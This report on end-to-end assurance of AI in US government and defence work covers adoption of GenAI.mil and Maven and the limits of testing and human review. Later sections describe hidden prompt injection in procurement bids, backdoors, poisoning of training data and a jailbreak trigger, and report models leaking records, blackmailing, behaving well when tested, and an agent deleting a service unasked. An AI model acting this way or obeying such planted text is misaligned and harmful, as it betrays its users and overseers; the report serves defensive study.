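# End-to-end assurance of AI in government and defence workflows

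## What is being assured, and what does "end to end" mean?

Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence that others can check, that a system has the properties its owners claim. Governments and armed forces now have to do this for general-purpose AI models, which they are adding to work designed for people and ordinary software, such as intelligence summaries, benefit decisions, procurement and military planning. End-to-end assurance covers the whole chain behind such work, from the data a company trained the model on to the day the government stops using the model.

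Assurance therefore has to cover a workflow, meaning the sequence of steps, people and systems an organisation uses to get a piece of work done. For example, when a defence office must send Congress a yearly report, staff collect the papers, one of them writes a draft, a superior corrects it and the department sends it off. Once a model writes the draft, the superior's corrections and the reader's trust both depend partly on a component that neither of them built. Assurance has to show that the whole workflow still does what it should, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the model is not pursuing an aim its users never gave it.

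### Models, agents and how governments attach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those in government use are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text, code and other material. They can summarise, draft or answer questions on almost any subject. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes their output as "convincing but not always correct". An agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, it might reply to emails, update software, or compile sources and draft a report from them (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, Breaking Defense, 2026).

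The simplest way to add a model to existing work is through a chat portal, a website where staff type a question or upload a document and read the reply. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since 2025) opened one called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. Its first model was Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). ChatGPT was added later, and OpenAI says its intended tasks include summarising policy documents, reviewing contract material and generating internal reports. Portal users copy the reply into the next step themselves, so at least one person sees the text.

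An agent removes some of that handling. Since the spring of 2026, GenAI.mil has included Agent Designer, a Gemini tool that lets staff build an agent by describing what they want in plain language. According to the War Department's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out several steps in a row, use various data sources and be shared with a whole team. Analysts can use them to turn sensitive images into memos, and comptrollers can build programs to examine financial data. Staff need no coding experience, so anyone with a login may now be able to develop government software.

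Governments also place models inside older programs. A prominent American case is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Maven gathers feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. In a single interface, a user selects a target, compares the strike options within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects. Large language models came later, through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. They let an analyst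 question the data in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and work up possible courses of action.

### How far adoption has gone

About 80,000 Pentagon staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025. By June 2026 the number was 1.5 million, according to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). At the start of July, the GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Growth then seems to have slowed, or officials stopped updating the number. In late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, still put the total at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, and said about half a million use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That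 same week, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two totals cannot both be right unless officials count users in different ways. The half-million near-daily users are the better guide to how much work passes through the portal, because the larger totals include anyone who has tried it once.

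Some of this growth followed from an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told every member of the department to learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, quoted his message to its staff.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Agents built with Agent Designer run at the same level. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, staff had built 103,000 agents and recorded 1.1 million sessions, each being one use of one agent by one person. That averages about eleven sessions per agent, so many agents have probably had little use beyond their makers' first trials, while a few popular ones serve thousands of people.

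Classified networks are the next step. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that had agreed to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret. Level 7 is above it. The agreements don't prove that the products are in use, and in September Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as something to come. Maven reached classified networks earlier. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's AI model, Claude, onto them, and Claude later powered Maven's language functions.

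Official inventories count AI use cases, which are specific scenarios in which someone employs AI. Pentagon officials reported 378 as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That count predates Agent Designer, and a list of scenarios cannot show how many separate agents staff have built since, so it is a poor measure of how many things need assurance.

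Across the wider federal government, the White House's Office of Management and Budget disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI for 2025, up 70 per cent in a year. Rogelberg, who reports that figure, does not split it between civilian and defence agencies. One clearly civilian entry is a system the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct and assign security levels. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the reported uses over three years, and that 11 small agencies together had 2 per cent of the 2025 total.

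The French army has developed its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier, while the United States has bought commercial models. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes plans for a trial with allies rather than daily use by a whole ministry.

Live operations have meanwhile moved ahead of the paperwork. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), later spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that figure, along with Mazol's figures that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.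 *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. CSIS also cites press reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president.

Most of these numbers come from officials who champion the system, and they measure pace, not how many of the 13,000 targets were the right ones. The totals also don't separate the language model's contribution from that of the older image recognition. Only one estimate does, and it comes from an anonymous official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The official attributed a tenfold gain in targeting speed to computer vision and a further fivefold gain to language models.

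### What assurance adds to testing, approval and compliance

Officials like to cite AI-drafted reports to Congress as a success. The number of reports the Pentagon had to send Congress rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said that he could load the papers for an annual report into the tool and, in five hours, get a draft that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil and come back a week later with what its members called "the best report we've written in the past five years". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports his account and notes that he did not identify the report.

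It may well have been excellent, but nobody outside the team can compare it with its predecessors or trace its statements to the source papers. Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all such gains. Assurance would require examining the source papers, the model's draft, the corrections staff made, and the rate of false statements in a sample of similar drafts.

Testing supplies part of that. In test and evaluation, a government runs trials to find out whether a system meets its requirements, including under realistic conditions. A trial yields evidence about the cases the testers chose and the version they had at the time. Assurance also requires an argument, based on that evidence, that the system will meet its requirements when people later use it in their office on documents the testers never saw.

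Security approval has a narrower scope. In the United States it takes the form of an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running a system on a government network. When Breaking Defense asked about the safety of the 103,000 agents, a Pentagon official said their authorisation at Impact Level 5 showed that the technology "meets rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". Taken literally, that statement is about protecting information, and an agent that protects every file it opens can still misreport what the files contain.

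Compliance means meeting a rule. If a rule requires a person to review every AI draft, an office complies once someone has read and signed each one. An assurer would have to find out whether that person would notice a false figure, perhaps by inserting known errors into a sample of drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### The links of the chain

The chain starts with *training data*, the material a model learns from. Much of it is web pages, books and code, and a government may add its own data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports Stanley as saying that the Pentagon will adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data. Training produces the *model*, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Engineers do not write those numbers by hand and cannot simply read them to find out what the model will do in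 a given case. The *supplier* is the company that trains, hosts and maintains the model, and there are often several. Maven has depended on Anthropic for its language model and on Palantir for the software around it. The French Army developed Berthier, so it should be able to open records that a buyer would have to request.

*Integration* connects the model to a particular office's data, tools and permissions. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a Pentagon task force that does this by placing technical experts in operational units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Choices at this stage determine what a fault can affect. In June 2026 the CDAO announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, a search tool holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). If a model answers from such a library,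 a superseded policy that hasn't been removed can appear in the answer.

*Inputs* are everything the model receives while it runs: the user's request, any standing instructions, and any accompanying documents, images or search results. The *output* may be a draft, a label on an image, a ranked list of options or a command to another program.

*Human review* is the point at which a person accepts, corrects or rejects the output. Pentagon staff are supposed to review what an agent drafts before they submit it, and the portal reminds users to double-check its answers. How well they do this depends partly on how many reviewers there are and how much time they have. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. A thousand targets in 24 hours is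 over 40 an hour. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long each decision takes, but the figures suggest that far fewer people now check each output before it is acted on.

*Action* is the effect in the world, such as the department sending the report, an agency refusing a claim or an aircraft dropping a bomb. With an agent, action can come before review. Breaking Defense recounts a case from outside government in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly tried to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again, without asking permission. The outage lasted 13 hours.

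The chain then loops back, because the system changes. An *update* may replace the model, alter its instructions or give it new tools. GenAI.mil went from one family of models to three in under nine months, and Stanley favours paying for licences that let the department keep revising its software. This is convenient, but evidence about one version may not hold for the next. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) therefore want officials to keep validating a model's reliability throughout its service, rather than only when they buy it.

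The last link is *withdrawal*, when an office stops using a model and goes back to some other way of working. The office may have little to go back to. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the terms of its contract, Michael conceded that he could not easily switch on other models in the classified systems where Claude was running.

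Checking each link separately would miss faults that arise between them. A good model attached to an out-of-date library gives out-of-date answers, and a conscientious reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

### Error, manipulation and misalignment

Ordinary error is a wrong result that nobody intended and that serves no hidden aim. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk once led, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives. DOGE cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for replacing its heating and air-conditioning system, according to court documents that Rogelberg cites. If a flag from the model led to that cancellation, a poor classification and a hasty reviewer would be enough to explain it.

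Manipulation is deliberate interference by a person or organisation that changes how an AI system behaves. For example, a company bidding for a government contract could hide an instruction in its proposal, in white text on a white page, telling any AI that reads the file to rate the bid highly. If the procurement officer's AI agent follows the instruction, the bidder has influenced the purchase without breaking into any government computer.

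Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims other than those its developer or user intended, whether or not an attacker is involved. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, compare a misaligned model to a disloyal employee with a valid pass. One of their concerns, applied to an office, is that an agent with access to controlled records might come across apparent wrongdoing and send the records to an outsider without being asked. Researchers have seen models do this kind of thing in experiments, along with sabotage and blackmail. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave the same way in real use as they do in contrived tests. They also distinguish misalignment from plain mistakes, which can leak secrets too.

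These failures have different causes but can look identical to the user. Suppose a summary of an intelligence report omits the one paragraph that contradicts its conclusion. The model may have missed the paragraph because the document was long. Someone may have hidden an instruction in the document to leave it out. Or the model may have omitted it in pursuit of an aim that it acquired by accident in training.

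The cause matters because it determines which evidence is useful. An office can estimate its rate of ordinary error by checking a fair sample of outputs. A sample is much weaker protection against an adversary, who will look for the case it missed, or against a model that behaves well when it detects a test. The categories also overlap. If a state plants material in training data so that a model quietly favours its interests, the state has manipulated the model and made it misaligned. Kiro's deletion of a working service looks like a blunder, but it could equally count as the pursuit of a goal by a route that no user would have approved.

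## Why do the usual tests and approvals miss faults in added-on AI?

When an office adds a model to its work, it usually relies on the checks it already had. A security official authorises the system, the buyer accepts it against a specification, testers try it in realistic conditions, and a person signs off its output. These checks were designed for software that follows rules written by engineers and stays the same until a new version is released. A frontier model learned its behaviour from data, does many jobs that nobody listed in advance, and may be replaced within months.

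### What an authorisation to operate covers

An American authorisation follows the Risk Management Framework, a series of steps set by NIST, the government's standards institute. The programme team grades the system by the sensitivity of its information and picks security controls, such as access rules, logging and patching, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred. Assessors check the controls, and the authorising official, a senior government leader, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced* that the official judges one combination of people, processes and technology performing one mission. The same software needs a separate authorisation when other people use it for another mission.

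The usual tests and approvals suit general-purpose models poorly. Someone who builds an agent on GenAI.mil may put the software to a new use without changing the software itself. Whoever approved the portal cannot have examined the 103,000 agents on it, because staff built them afterwards.

Approval is also no guarantee that a model's answers are right. The Pentagon's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) requires an authorisation for the infrastructure that hosts a model, but not for the model itself. The system's owners must add a cybersecurity assessment of the model, with test results, to the file, and the authorising official should take performance figures into account. But authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", and adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless the risk changes.

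This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else checks the answers. But it is misleading to cite the authorisation as evidence that agents are safe, as Pentagon officials did.

Approval is also slow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that an authorisation can take up to two years, by which time a model is out of date (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). The department now wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. A faster process would bring in newer models, but the official would still check only security.

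### Acceptance against a specification

In ordinary procurement, the buyer lists what a system must do, the supplier demonstrates each item, and the buyer accepts the system once every item passes. This works if the list is right, if engineers can trace the system's behaviour to its code, and if staff keep using the version the buyer accepted.

Conventional software can fail the first of these conditions. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, mentions the case. The GAO found in 1992 that the software counted time in tenths of a second, and because one tenth has no exact form in binary, each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off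 by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to move and restart the battery far more often.

Engineers could at least find that fault, work out its size and write a correction. CNAS argues that engineers can't do this with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, because their behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than code that an engineer could correct.

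Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no learned model, shows that a faulty specification can cause harm by itself. From 2015 the government searched for welfare overpayments by taking a person's yearly income from tax records, spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would be assigned A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported none. The result was a debt they did not owe. The software met its specification, so it would have passed an acceptance test. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million covering 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

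Lawyers could read Robodebt's rule and see what was wrong with it, but the buyer of a general-purpose model has trouble even listing what it must do. People often use generative AI for purposes quite different from those its developers trained it for. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks it is reliable for, according to the DoD guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems (2025). An office can specify that a summary must be under 300 words, but it is much harder to specify what a commander would want the summary to keep.

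The approved version of an AI system may not stay in use for long. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a shared testing framework drawn up by British officials for the public sector, advises teams to retest a model whenever its data, its version or the software around it changes. An office that rents its model from a supplier can follow that advice only if the supplier announces each change.

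### What a clean test can show

Operational testing is meant to catch what a specification leaves out. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets demanding rules for it. Testers must keep some test data hidden from the developers, include erroneous inputs, and try the AI as part of the whole system. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. As issued in December 2024, however, the manual does not apply to systems that learn by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which 1.7 million Pentagon staff can now use. The Pentagon has promised to update the manual when test procedures for these systems mature.

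The DoD guidebook describes testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and gives one reason. Aircraft testers try an aircraft at chosen speeds and heights and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly between those points. A tiny change in a trained model's input can produce a very different output, so standard test designs make the model look more predictable than it is and miss its worst behaviour. More frequent testing would help, and the GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and to test in repeated rounds. But the GAO warned in June 2026 that faster fielding may outpace the Pentagon's independent testing office (Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)).

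Even perfectly designed tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When they do all pass, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is therefore one in 1,000.

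Even after 3,000 clean tests, a service handling 1.7 million requests a day, or one for each GenAI.mil user, could still fail 1,700 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show this. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about five million clean tests, and they would have to start again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

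The bound also assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the tests are independent. If the testers catch only 60 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. If the model's mistakes depend mainly on the document, 3,000 questions about the same 100 documents may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. After 100 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 per cent.

The most important assumption is that future requests will resemble the test requests, and an adversary can make sure that they don't. For example, a model might always give a false answer when it sees one odd phrase that turns up in ordinary work once in ten billion requests. Random testing will almost certainly miss the phrase, and the measured failure rate will be correct for ordinary users. But someone who knows the phrase can put it in every document they send, raising the failure rate for those documents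 to 100 per cent. The 3/*n* bound limits how *often* bad inputs turn up by chance, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

For this reason, the DoD guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests adversarial searches, in which each result guides the next attempt. A search that finds no weakness doesn't prove that none exists, since another attacker may have more time or a better idea.

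### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent prepares a briefing in five steps: it finds the papers, extracts the figures, summarises each paper, drafts the text and fills in the official template. Each step is right 98 per cent of the time, which would pass many acceptance tests. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, all five steps are right in 90.4 per cent of briefings (0.98⁵), and the other 9.6 per cent contain at least one fault. With 20 such steps, about a third of briefings would contain a fault.

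A person then reviews the result. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults, 3.8 per cent of all briefings still pass with a fault, and this rises to 6.7 per cent if the reviewer catches 30 per cent. The quality of the whole workflow therefore depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which most offices have never measured.

### Do reviewers catch what is left?

Recent experiments suggest that 60 per cent is generous. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

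*EduPanel* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. Researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts who reviewed the ratings caught 44 per cent of the errors. They did best when the planted rating was four points out (55 per cent) and worst when it was two points out (29 per cent). They also objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

At those rates, the reviewer checking 1,000 briefings from the five-step agent would stop 42 of the roughly 96 faulty ones and pass the other 54. The reviewer would also stop about 90 sound briefings. About two out of three objections would therefore be mistaken, and a busy office may soon learn to ignore them.

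Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Government reviewers usually have the same disincentive, since checking a draft's sources may take an afternoon and approving it takes one click.

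Researchers call this over-reliance automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The effect was weaker or absent where experts did tasks like their own work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to be careful. That is a fair objection to the older evidence, but the physicians and teaching experts were specialists and still missed more than half of the errors.

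The best military evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the 2022 group, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

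Military training may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The experiment counted over-reliance only when people followed wrong advice, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice something the AI had left out.

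Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6 per cent). That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a reviewer who hears that a model is "authorised" may trust its answers more even though the authorisation covered only security. Better models could have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An office therefore cannot measure its reviewers' performance once, while the model is new and they are suspicious of it, and assume that the figure will hold.

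Time pressure makes review harder still. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. People can also err by overriding a system that is right. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

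Reviewers with plenty of time also miss faults. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the IT system it uses to penalise welfare claimants. It had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in a Robodebt case. The corrected version, published that October, dropped 14 of the original 141 references and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee, and the department said the recommendations stood.

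Both the consultancy and the department had accepted the document before an outsider read it closely. A spot check might also have missed the faults. If all 14 dropped references were false, someone who looked up five of the document's original references at random would have had a 59 per cent chance of finding no false ones.

### When the same cases defeat every check

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but real errors rarely are. When errors are correlated across the steps of a chain, fewer cases are faulty. If all five steps of the briefing agent fail on the same difficult papers, 2 per cent of briefings are faulty instead of 9.6 per cent. But those briefings are wrong at every step, and a reviewer who compares the summary with the extracted figures will find that they agree.

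Correlation between the checks does more harm. Suppose half of the faults are glaring and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are plausible and the reviewer catches 30 per cent, so the average is still 60 per cent. A second reviewer will tend to miss the same plausible faults. Together the two let through 25 per cent of faults, or 2.4 per cent of all briefings, and nearly all the remaining faults are plausible ones. If their misses were independent, they would let through 16 per cent of faults, or 1.5 per cent of briefings.

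Using AI systems as extra reviewers has the same problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so pooling different systems helped. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the seven errors that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

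AI reviewers struggle to catch omissions because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports tests in which models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When asked for one overall score, a model rated a note with an omission below the complete version only 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This rose to 79 per cent when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then looked for each fact in the note. But a practical version of this method, which flagged a note if it found any critical fact missing, caught only about a fifth of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the complete ones.

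A human reviewer could use the method by listing the source papers' important points before opening the model's draft. But the reviewer would then have to read the papers, which is much of the work the office adopted the model to avoid.

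## How could someone manipulate an AI system used by government?

Someone who wants a government AI system to give wrong answers can interfere at almost any stage, from training to daily use. They could plant text on web pages that a developer later uses for training, recruit one of the developer's engineers, swap the model file on a server, edit an agent's standing instructions, or hide a command in a document the model will read. These routes differ in how much access the attacker needs and how far the effect spreads. Planting text on the web needs no special access and could affect every user of a model. A doctored document is easier to produce but affects only the offices that open it.

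### Degrading a model and subverting it

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes between sabotaging a model and subverting it. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion leaves the model looking competent but makes it serve the attacker. A saboteur might make an intelligence agency's model bad at translation, whereas a subverter might make it play down reports about one country while still translating well. Performance tests will often reveal sabotage, but a subverted model can pass them.

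Banerjee and Aarne describe three grades of subversion. The mildest is systematic bias, in which a model leans the same way whoever is asking, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party. It worries them least because evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger might be an odd phrase, signs that the model is working on government software, or a mark on a vehicle that makes an autonomous drone hold its fire.

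The most serious form of manipulation is a sophisticated secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. A model with such a loyalty would not need a trigger to act on it. It would look for opportunities, choose its own methods and conceal what it was doing.

Backdoors and politically biased models already exist, although bias alone is not evidence of an attack. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne considered sophisticated loyalties a future risk. They judged that models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for somebody else, but might gain these soon. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement is less reassuring now. Researchers have also built a narrower kind of loyalty, which falls between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty.

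### Poisoning public training data

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker cannot be sure that the developer will collect the material or that it will get through the filters that remove junk.

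Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely an attacker is to get text into an AI model's training data by commenting on ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from a public web archive. They then simulated planted comments, without posting any on live sites. About 72 per cent survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a random page a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. That is low, but 0.13 per cent of the archive is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training set. Commercial developers may filter more strictly than the open system tested here.

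An attacker who gets text into the training data also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After further training on clean examples of helpful conversation, a normal step in development, the preference fell to 54 per cent, less than three points above that of an unpoisoned model. Less of the preference survived in larger models than in smaller ones.

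This fits the weak evidence that propaganda of this kind succeeds. Russia's Pravda network of roughly 150 websites has published millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies' web crawlers. In a separate essay, Banerjee found no good evidence that training on the articles had changed any model. Chatbots do sometimes cite Pravda pages when they search the web, mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage.

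Training on public text has created at least one backdoor in a commercial model, apparently by accident. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes prompts that defeat models' safety rules, and many of them circulate on X. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on so much of this material that typing Pliny's name in a certain form switched off the model's safeguards.

It is less clear whether anyone has done this deliberately. *AI Integrity* describes Pliny backdooring a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, by placing text in public code repositories, and cites an account that Pliny co-wrote. In an essay, however, Banerjee reports knowing of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so the DeepSeek case is weak evidence that deliberate poisoning already happens.

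### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents for large and small models. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and repeated every combination three times.

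The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish whenever it was given a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

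Smaller experiments supported this. When the team implanted a second behaviour, switching from English to German, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even after they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But 250 is not a universal threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with its size and how far its training has progressed.

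Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to implant, because the model only has to link one fixed phrase to one kind of output, without judging whom to help or when to stay quiet. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the language-switching experiment more clean training gradually weakened the effect. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's frontier models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data according to a complex policy.

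### Harder behaviours need more poison

Two experiments in 2026 tested more dangerous behaviours, though neither repeated the original at a larger scale. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The trigger was meant to make an agent run a command that downloaded and started an attacker's program. The attack still worked after all the clean training. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

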